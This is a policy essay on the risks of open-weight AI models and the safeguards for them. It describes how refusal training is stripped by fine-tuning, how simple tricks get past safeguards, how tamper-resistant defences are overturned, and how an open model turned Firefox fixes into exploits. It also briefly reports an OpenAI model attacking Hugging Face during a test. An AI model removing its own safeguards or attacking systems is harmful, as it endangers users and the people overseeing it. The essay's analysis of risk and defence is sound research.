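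Software and hardware seem to limit drones in different ways. Drones with autonomous guidance hit their targets much more often than similar drones without it, so software was limiting what each aircraft could do. The number of aircraft still depends on factories, parts and money. In 2024 Ukraine had plenty of drones, but only one in 200 had AI, which suggests that reliable software was then scarcer than hardware. If nearly every new drone has autonomous guidance and output still falls short of what the army wants, hardware will have become the main barrier.

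Evidence from armies is less useful for judging what lone attackers can do. Police and courts could help by recording whether attempted drone attacks failed because the attacker couldn't get parts, couldn't make the software work or lacked some other skill. If software problems became a rare cause of failure while attempts increased, prevention would have to rely more on controlling physical goods.

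## Whether open weights add to harm

A criminal who uses an open-weight model to write a scam email could probably have written it with a closed model, or by hand. Counting every crime that involves an open model therefore overstates the harm that open release causes. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible.

The evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others. Sexual images made with open models have documented victims. For hacking, researchers have shown in tests what open models can do, but investigators have traced few real attacks to them. For biological weapons, the only evidence is from tests and forecasts.

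### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Compare what attackers can do with the open model and what they could do without it.
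5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

A model that helps a novice with $1,000 may be useless to an intelligence agency that already employs experts. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave the attacker vague and should specify six things before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time.

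The fourth step depends on what the open model is compared with. It may add a lot of risk over a web search but very little over a closed model whose filters are easy to get round. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

When they checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps, they found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make the studies wrong. Most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was already available, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November.

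### The test applied to altered sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. The makers are mostly individuals or online groups, and they target people they know or public figures.

This abuse is older than open image models. People had used Photoshop for it for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already used simpler AI to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. Social media companies could remove images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals across several sites.

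Open models still added a good deal to the harm. Someone can fine-tune one to produce images of a particular person, then share the fine-tuned model with people who have no skill at photo editing. The developer of a closed image model can block requests for such images, but users of an open model can easily get round its restrictions.

Defence is hard because many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, and nobody can recall them. Kapoor and colleagues think governments and websites can still act against versions made for abuse, and against the images themselves. They are most unsure how much abuse will move to encrypted or anonymous services. They conclude that open models add considerable risk here, which is hard to dispute because there are real victims.

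#### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, has documented the same pattern. For an October 2023 report, it examined one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law.

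Offenders had trained image models on pictures of abused children to make new images of the same children. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. This is strong evidence that open weights contributed to the harm, because a closed service could have refused the requests or reported the user.

The Internet Watch Foundation found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These totals don't separate open models from closed ones, so they can't show how much of the increase came from open models.

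### Small increases that add up

The main weakness of the marginal-risk test is that a series of releases can each add little and together add a lot. Suppose *C*<sub>0</sub> is the ability of the best open model today and *C<sub>n</sub>* is the ability of the best one after *n* more releases. Each release adds *C<sub>n</sub>* − *C*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, and together they add

(*C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>0</sub>) + (*C*<sub>2</sub> − *C*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*C<sub>n</sub>* − *C*<sub>*n*−1</sub>) = *C<sub>n</sub>* − *C*<sub>0</sub>

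If developers may publish any model that scores less than 10 points above existing open models on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases in a row could each add 9 points and pass, leaving open models 90 points above where they started.

Something similar happened on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks from known browser flaws, in the summer of 2026:

| Model | Month | Score | Gain on the previous model | Gain since GLM-5.2 |
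|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | 8 points | 8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | 22 points | 30 points |

The last gain is approximate because CAISI reported Kimi K3's score and Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's. Moonshot could have argued in July that Kimi K3 added only 8 points. Z.ai could then have measured GLM-5.3 against Kimi K3, so that GLM-5.3 appeared to add less than it would have in June.

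Comparing open models with the best closed ones has the same flaw. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for releases that exceed the closed frontier, so each advance in closed models raises how capable an open model can be before it gets those checks.

For this reason, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss release, recommends considering absolute as well as marginal risk. An absolute limit would catch a gradual rise in risk, but it could also block a model that adds no risk because several similar models are already public. It is probably best to report both figures and measure the total increase from a fixed date. No single developer would be responsible for that total, so a government or an industry body would have to track it.

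### Hacking

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model this way, and hackers already had free tools. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

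A study from October 2026 casts doubt on that judgement. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before the repaired version reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's tests of whether GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to attack people who hadn't yet received them. The model succeeded against all six versions tested. These were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). An attacker could have stolen a user's files or saved passwords just by getting them to visit a web page.

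Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, cost over $100,000, or more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. A first-time attacker would probably pay between $1,000 and $16,000, which a small criminal group could still afford.

The result is limited in two ways. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after another $100,000 or so of computing, although Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The researchers also paid to use GLM-5.3 through hosting services, none of which stopped them, so the study measures the model's ability more than the effect of publishing its weights. The weights would matter if the hosts began blocking such work, because an attacker could then rent a server and run a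 copy.

#### What the open model added

Closed models could already do this sort of work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. That rate isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, whereas GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes available for each version. Anthropic also counted only attacks that let the attacker run code, which is harder than reading a file.

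Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so it is more useful to compare GLM-5.3 with most criminals' realistic alternatives, which were an older open model or a closed one with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, and that the same tricks failed on Anthropic's protected models. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and Epoch's results also suggest this.

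How much this matters depends on how fast people install updates. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks already target known flaws that companies haven't repaired. In 2025 companies took a median of 43 days to repair critical flaws, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). If an attacker needs two days and a company needs 43, the company is exposed for about six weeks. Skilled attackers could already attack during much of that time, so the open model mainly increases the number of people who can.

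#### Attacks outside the laboratory

Recorded attacks are much weaker evidence so far. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Agents are programs that let a model carry out a series of actions. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that open weights were involved.

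A security consultant also told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, as *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June. The discussion shows interest, and perhaps intent, but it doesn't show that anyone had used the model to break into anything.

### Biology

Wallace and colleagues conducted the most detailed public study of whether an open release adds biological risk. They tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

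They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers, to make it better at solving biology problems and using a web browser. They compared the result with three open models and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that had no refusal training.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open models, though on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. It was good at answering long written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

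OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model gives novices real help that lets them create a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model didn't reach this level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible.

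That conclusion seems reasonable for August 2025. If anything, the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because nobody had fine-tuned the rival models for harm. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and the tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A model can also be good at answering questions without being much use in a laboratory.

#### Evidence since gpt-oss

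A better test is to give novices real laboratory work. In a mid-2025 trial, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with leading language models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, which resembled steps in making a virus, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models have improved a lot since.

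Developers have become less confident that their models are harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Open models have since matched some of these closed models in general ability, but that doesn't show that they are equally good at biology.

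The cybersecurity results in the gpt-oss study show how quickly such findings go out of date. In August 2025, even the version trained for hacking failed every simulated network attack unless given hints. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a year later. Wallace and colleagues forecast that even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continued, so their reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

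### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights say broad access helps defenders. There is plenty of evidence that AI helps defenders in computer security. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws in a single release after an early version of Mythos Preview found them. An earlier closed model had led to 22 fixes. Fasano and colleagues say the organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

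But none of those defenders needed public weights. Z.ai didn't need them either to find flaws, since a developer can look for flaws before it publishes a model. The company has listed 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These cases support giving defenders good models early, which a company can do with or without an open release.

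#### When a defender needed the weights

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is better evidence for the letter's claim. The company turned to an open model after closed models refused to help, because their filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

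The open model was GLM-5.2, which the company used to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that AI cut the analysis from days to hours. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other attack data inside the company. Checking defenders' identities in advance could prevent the refusals, but defenders would still have to send that data to an outside service.

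In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a post on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) urges other security teams to set up an open model before they need one. That is good advice for a company with capable staff and a suitable server, but a small hospital probably has neither. An attacker, meanwhile, needs only one skilled person and can choose the weakest target.

#### The time it takes to repair

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that security has favoured attackers so far because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could reduce that advantage if defenders could use it to find nearly all the flaws first. But a patch protects people only once they install it, and open models now help attackers in the meantime.

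*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks for safety checks. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, so two weeks is long enough for a browser maker to send out an update or two. But a typical company takes 43 days to repair a critical flaw, about three times as long. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, which would help even if every AI developer published its weights.

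Open models probably help attackers more than defenders in the first weeks after a big improvement, particularly against organisations that update slowly. Well-maintained software may later become safer as a result. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts also expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, while Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance.

#### Biology and images

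Amodei claims that biology favours attackers because vaccines take far longer than software repairs. His claim is more convincing than the letter's general one, because even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, companies would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The Hugging Face case is not relevant to his claim.

His claim is about what would happen if an attacker succeeded, though, and doesn't show that an open model would make success likely. There is no record of such an attack to learn from, so the case for caution rests on how large the harm could be and how hard it would be to repair.

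Image generators clearly help people who make sexual images more than they help the victims of those images, because victims cannot use a generator to protect themselves and websites can remove a picture only after someone has shared it.

### Harm done through closed models

Closed models also cause serious harm, sometimes on a scale that someone with one computer would struggle to match. In the eleven days from 29 December 2025, Grok, the closed AI system on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images. It counted sexualised images, a broader category than the illegal images the IWF counts, so the two organisations' figures aren't comparable.

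The Grok case shows that a closed model is only as safe as its owner chooses to make it. But after the public outcry, X restricted the feature for everyone, which nobody could do for the image models on the forum that the IWF examined.

Hackers use closed models as well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own models during a test, with no criminal involved.

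These cases weaken the claim that keeping weights private prevents serious misuse. They don't show that closed models cause more harm than open ones, because developers of closed models can see much of what happens on their services and publish some of it. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with the developer, so public lists of AI-assisted attacks probably undercount those that used open models.

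### The data that would settle it

Bengio and colleagues find that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Investigators often can't tell which model someone used. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If a stranger had run an open model on a private server, perhaps no developer could have identified it.

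Police forces and security firms could record which model was used whenever they find one on a seized computer or in a hosting company's logs. They should note whether it was open or closed, whether someone had modified it, and how sure they are. They should also include failed attempts to cause harm, since those show what still stops people.

Even perfect attribution would not show whether open models added to harm. If they were used in 60 per cent of attacks, attackers who had no access to them might have used closed models or older tools instead. Researchers would need to compare similar places or periods with different access to an open model.

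Researchers could do this with GLM-5.3, which could attack Firefox but apparently not Chrome, at least with the methods Epoch tried. If attacks on recently repaired Firefox flaws rose after Z.ai published the weights and attacks on similar Chrome flaws didn't, that would be good evidence that the release had added to the harm. Researchers would have to allow for other models released at about the same time, and for hosted access to GLM-5.3. A delay between hosted access and publication of the weights would help them separate the effects of each, but two weeks is probably too short to show a clear difference.

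Nobody should wait for comparable data on pandemics. The best substitute is a larger version of the novice trial, using harmless organisms. One group would use a modified open model, another a protected closed model, and a third only the internet. If the first group did clearly better than both others, open weights would be adding to the danger. If the two AI groups did equally well, the closed model's safeguards would be making little difference.

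## Whether safeguards can survive in downloadable weights

A closed model's filters, monitoring and account bans work outside its weights, so a download doesn't have to include them. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, which helps a school or business that wants them, but anyone else can leave them off. The only protection in every copy is what training put into the weights or kept out of them.

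### Why refusals come off so easily

For most models, the safeguard is refusal training, a short stage after the main training that teaches the model to decline certain requests. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who called such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

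A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless examples may accidentally weaken the model's refusals. When someone removes refusals on purpose, only that person needs any skill, because everyone else can download the result. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind made it comply with harmful requests far more often while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

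### What would count as success

No safeguard can survive unlimited training, because someone with enough data and chips could teach a dangerous skill to a model that never had it. A realistic aim is to make restoring the skill about as expensive as that:

*R* = *C*<sub>undo</sub> / *C*<sub>learn</sub>

Here *C*<sub>undo</sub> is the lowest cost of restoring the skill to the protected model, and *C*<sub>learn</sub> is the cost of teaching it to a similar model that never learned it. If those costs are $500 and $50,000, then *R* is 0.01 and the safeguard has only hidden the skill. A safeguard would succeed if its *R* were close to 1.

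Teaching the skill to a model that never learned it must also be expensive. If anyone can do it for $100, even an *R* of 1 protects nobody. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the more ambitious goal of making safeguards so hard to remove that the effort would be closer to retraining the whole model than to a little fine-tuning.

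### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, rather than training the model to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens, to see whether leaving out some biology would make them lastingly ignorant of it. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of training. A gentler version, used in the final stage, had a small model review the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

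The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the models the missing knowledge either.

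This is the best result so far for any safeguard in open weights, but the attack was cheap. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the October 2026 rate for H100s. A serious attacker could afford a hundred times as much. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, acknowledge that even thousands of steps of hostile training may cost only tens of dollars. They don't know whether finding suitable training text would be a bigger obstacle.

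The questions also tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. They came from a public multiple-choice set on which always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model couldn't compare the options.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

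Dropping whole documents wastes harmless text and can still miss a dangerous passage in an article about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the original never reached the model.

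The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but didn't affect their scores in subjects further from medicine.

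The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard it would be to teach. To measure that difficulty, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. They did the same with a model that had been through unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. The unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-filtered one. If we treat the token-filtered model as one that never learned medicine, the *R* for unlearning is only about 0.08.

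Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training, with every method the researchers used. This trend is worrying because the largest open models have over a thousand times as many weights as the largest model in this experiment.

#### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut this way. The two models did about equally well on biology after the researchers trained both to stop refusing. They concluded that filtering had not led to "easy wins".

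Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering depends on how developers do it. They can't tell which details matter, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for the filter. But across studies, they see filtering work better when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a general tendency, such as producing abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering works better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours.

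Halving a dataset also leaves a lot of material in it. If 200 documents explain a laboratory technique, a model trained on half of them still has 100 to learn from, whereas a filter that catches 99 per cent leaves two. Even two might be enough for a very large model, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example need stricter filters. The gpt-oss result is therefore stronger evidence against mild filtering than against filtering in general. Wallace and colleagues point out that the result may even be slightly reassuring, because an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

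#### Giving the model what it missed

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it as text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with the summary of a scientific paper containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, made the supplied text much less useful. But no defence they tried withstood hostile fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

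O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without help. Their argument is reasonable if a single paper contains the answer, but less so if the attacker has fifty papers and doesn't understand how they fit together. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online, so a model that lacks information about a subject may also be worse at searching for answers about it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

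### Why biology is easier to filter than computer security

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular experimental findings. The American AI company Thinking Machines gives laboratory protocols, reagents and results as examples in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). A model learns these from specific documents and usually can't work them out by reasoning alone, so a developer can leave those documents out of the training data and still teach the model most of biology. The company presents this as a hypothesis and warns that a capable enough model might work out some of the missing information.

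In computer security, attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, so a filter that removed this knowledge would also make the model worse at writing safe software. If a developer removed only detailed accounts of past attacks, a model that is good at programming could still try attacks on a test computer and correct its mistakes. This kind of trial and error is harder with viruses, because a model that lacks a fact about a virus can't check its guesses without a laboratory.

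Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering. Kimi K3's weakness at advanced hacking suggests some separation may still be possible, but it doesn't show that the weakness would survive fine-tuning.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Filtering can't help a developer that has already trained its model on unfiltered data. Developers can apply unlearning and tamper-resistant training to finished models. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later hostile training fail, either because the model doesn't pick up the harmful behaviour or because it loses its general ability in the process.

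Researchers test such a defence by training the protected model on harmful examples, as an attacker would. They then measure how often it complies with dangerous requests and how well it does on ordinary tasks. The defence succeeds if the model keeps refusing or becomes useless.

The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that repeated the tests of two well-known defences. Changing details such as the random starting point or the format of the questions was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

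Zloczower and colleagues made an even simpler change and ran the attack for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three settings, for 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. At one setting, all six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished within 0.013 of the undefended version on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

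The defences had some partial successes. One kept harmfulness low on one model throughout the attack, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. These results don't rule out a better defence, but they give developers little reason to rely on the current ones.

The attacker has the advantage of acting last. A developer has to design its defence around an expected attack before publishing the weights. The attacker can then study the weights and choose how long to train, and the developer can't respond. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences, including the six they tested, and found that all 15 relied on limited assumptions about what the attacker would do.

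Unlearning has held up no better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research showing that unlearning tends to obscure dangerous knowledge without removing it, and that a very small amount of further training can undo its effects. These methods may still be useful as an extra layer. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model resisted some attacks better after circuit breaking. But developers shouldn't count on these methods lasting when they decide whether to publish a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.

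### Putting a dangerous skill in a removable part

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers, and training a second, unfiltered model for them is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. Most of the team work at the company AE Studio or at Anthropic.

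In their design, part of each layer of the model consists of a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. For an input *x*, that part produces

*y* = *E*<sub>core</sub>(*x*) + *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *m<sub>k</sub>E<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)

where *E*<sub>1</sub> to *E<sub>k</sub>* are the modules and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When a training text has the label "virology", the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the core always learns, and the software sometimes switches on a random module so that the core gets used to working with or without it. Most of the specialised virology therefore ends up in its own module, and the developer can delete that module before publishing the weights.

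Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Their models had between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Deleting a module left a model about as weak in the subject as filtering would have. One training run produced five versions, one with no modules and four with a single module each, using a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. A developer that wanted only a public version and a full version would save about half the computing.

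The modular method also works better than filtering when labels are missing. With half the labels missing, the filtered models could predict text on the supposedly removed subjects as well as an ordinary model could after 85 per cent of its training. For the modular model, the figure was 60 per cent. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled texts on that subject. Removal was still far from complete, although some of the remaining ability reflects general skill with language.

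The modules have faced only a weak attack so far. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover some of it. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is a poor guide to whether a model can hack. The computer security module was trained on research papers, while the core was trained on ordinary code, so deleting the module might leave much of the practical skill in the core.

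Nobody yet knows whether the separation would work in a large commercial model or survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes related experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights. Those experiments trained add-on parts for a finished model, so they don't settle whether a developer could isolate what a model that size learns in its original training. A developer using this method would also have to keep the full version from leaking.

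### Testing the model without its safeguards

Because the safeguards may not last, a developer needs to know what its model can do without them. A tampering test, such as the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, can show this. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Thinking Machines has since reported one for its Inkling models. It trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which looked at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company said its approach would have to change as its models got closer to the best available.

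According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards grows with the model's size. It therefore advises developers to estimate this gap before training, while they can still change the model's size or training data. It also recommends testing again after any important change to the model, its tools or the form of release.

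A tampering test is only as informative as the attack it imitates. A developer that spends $10,000 on a test learns little about what an attacker with a million dollars could do. The developer should therefore report whether the model was still getting more dangerous when testing stopped. If it was, the result is only a lower bound on the danger, and the developer should keep testing.

### Releasing a model in stages

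Staged release lets a developer learn from real users while it can still withdraw the model. Thinking Machines suggests several kinds of access that could come before publishing the weights:

| Access | What it can teach |
|---|---|
| Defenders use the model through a service | Which weaknesses they need to repair before attackers have the model |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers | How well customised versions can detect and block attacks |
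| Vetted researchers examine its internal workings | How its safeguards fail and what it can do without them |
| The public uses it under monitoring | How people try to misuse it |

Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights.

Monitored access is better at revealing accidents and casual misuse than at revealing a serious attacker's plans. An attacker who expects the weights to be public in a month can wait and then work in private. Defenders can still use that month to make repairs, even if the attacker reveals nothing.

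A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that users would need its permission to run the whole model. But Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part, and that constant communication with the server would slow the model down. Encryption could in principle prevent people from running a model without the developer's cooperation, but existing methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

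The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Placing a model in the yellow zone is difficult because this depends partly on how long its safeguards will last, which tests have often overestimated.

Thinking Machines says that a staged release should not automatically end with open weights. It has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or stopping, though it plans to publish more detailed rules. Developers should set those rules before the first stage begins. Otherwise, a company under pressure to publish could treat a few weeks without incident as proof of safety, even though that is far too short a time to reveal a rare but catastrophic misuse.

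## Whether law can govern release and use

Since safeguards in downloadable weights may not last, governments may want to rely on the law instead. They can regulate publishing a model, sending it abroad, hosting it for other people, and using it. A rule on any of these may work well against a company but hardly at all against someone at home.

### Rules on release

A testing duty requires the developer to look for dangers before it publishes a model, but may still let the developer decide whether to publish. Under a licensing system, the developer can't publish until the government agrees. Liability leaves the developer free to publish but makes it pay if its carelessness contributes to harm.

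Some opponents of a ban on Chinese models favour testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting models into the American market only if they pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Losing the American market is a serious threat to a developer that sells services there, but much less of one to a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

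Liability works only if the victim can identify the developer, prove that the model contributed to the harm, and collect the money. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets publishes a model that helps someone cause $10 billion in damage. The developer can pay only 0.5% of that, so liability gives it little more reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $50 million one. A government could require insurance, but small groups that couldn't get it would be unable to publish. New product-liability rules in the European Union (EU) cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

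### The rules already in force

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for open models. It normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Open-source developers are exempt only from preparing the technical documents. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use, so a model with public weights may not qualify.

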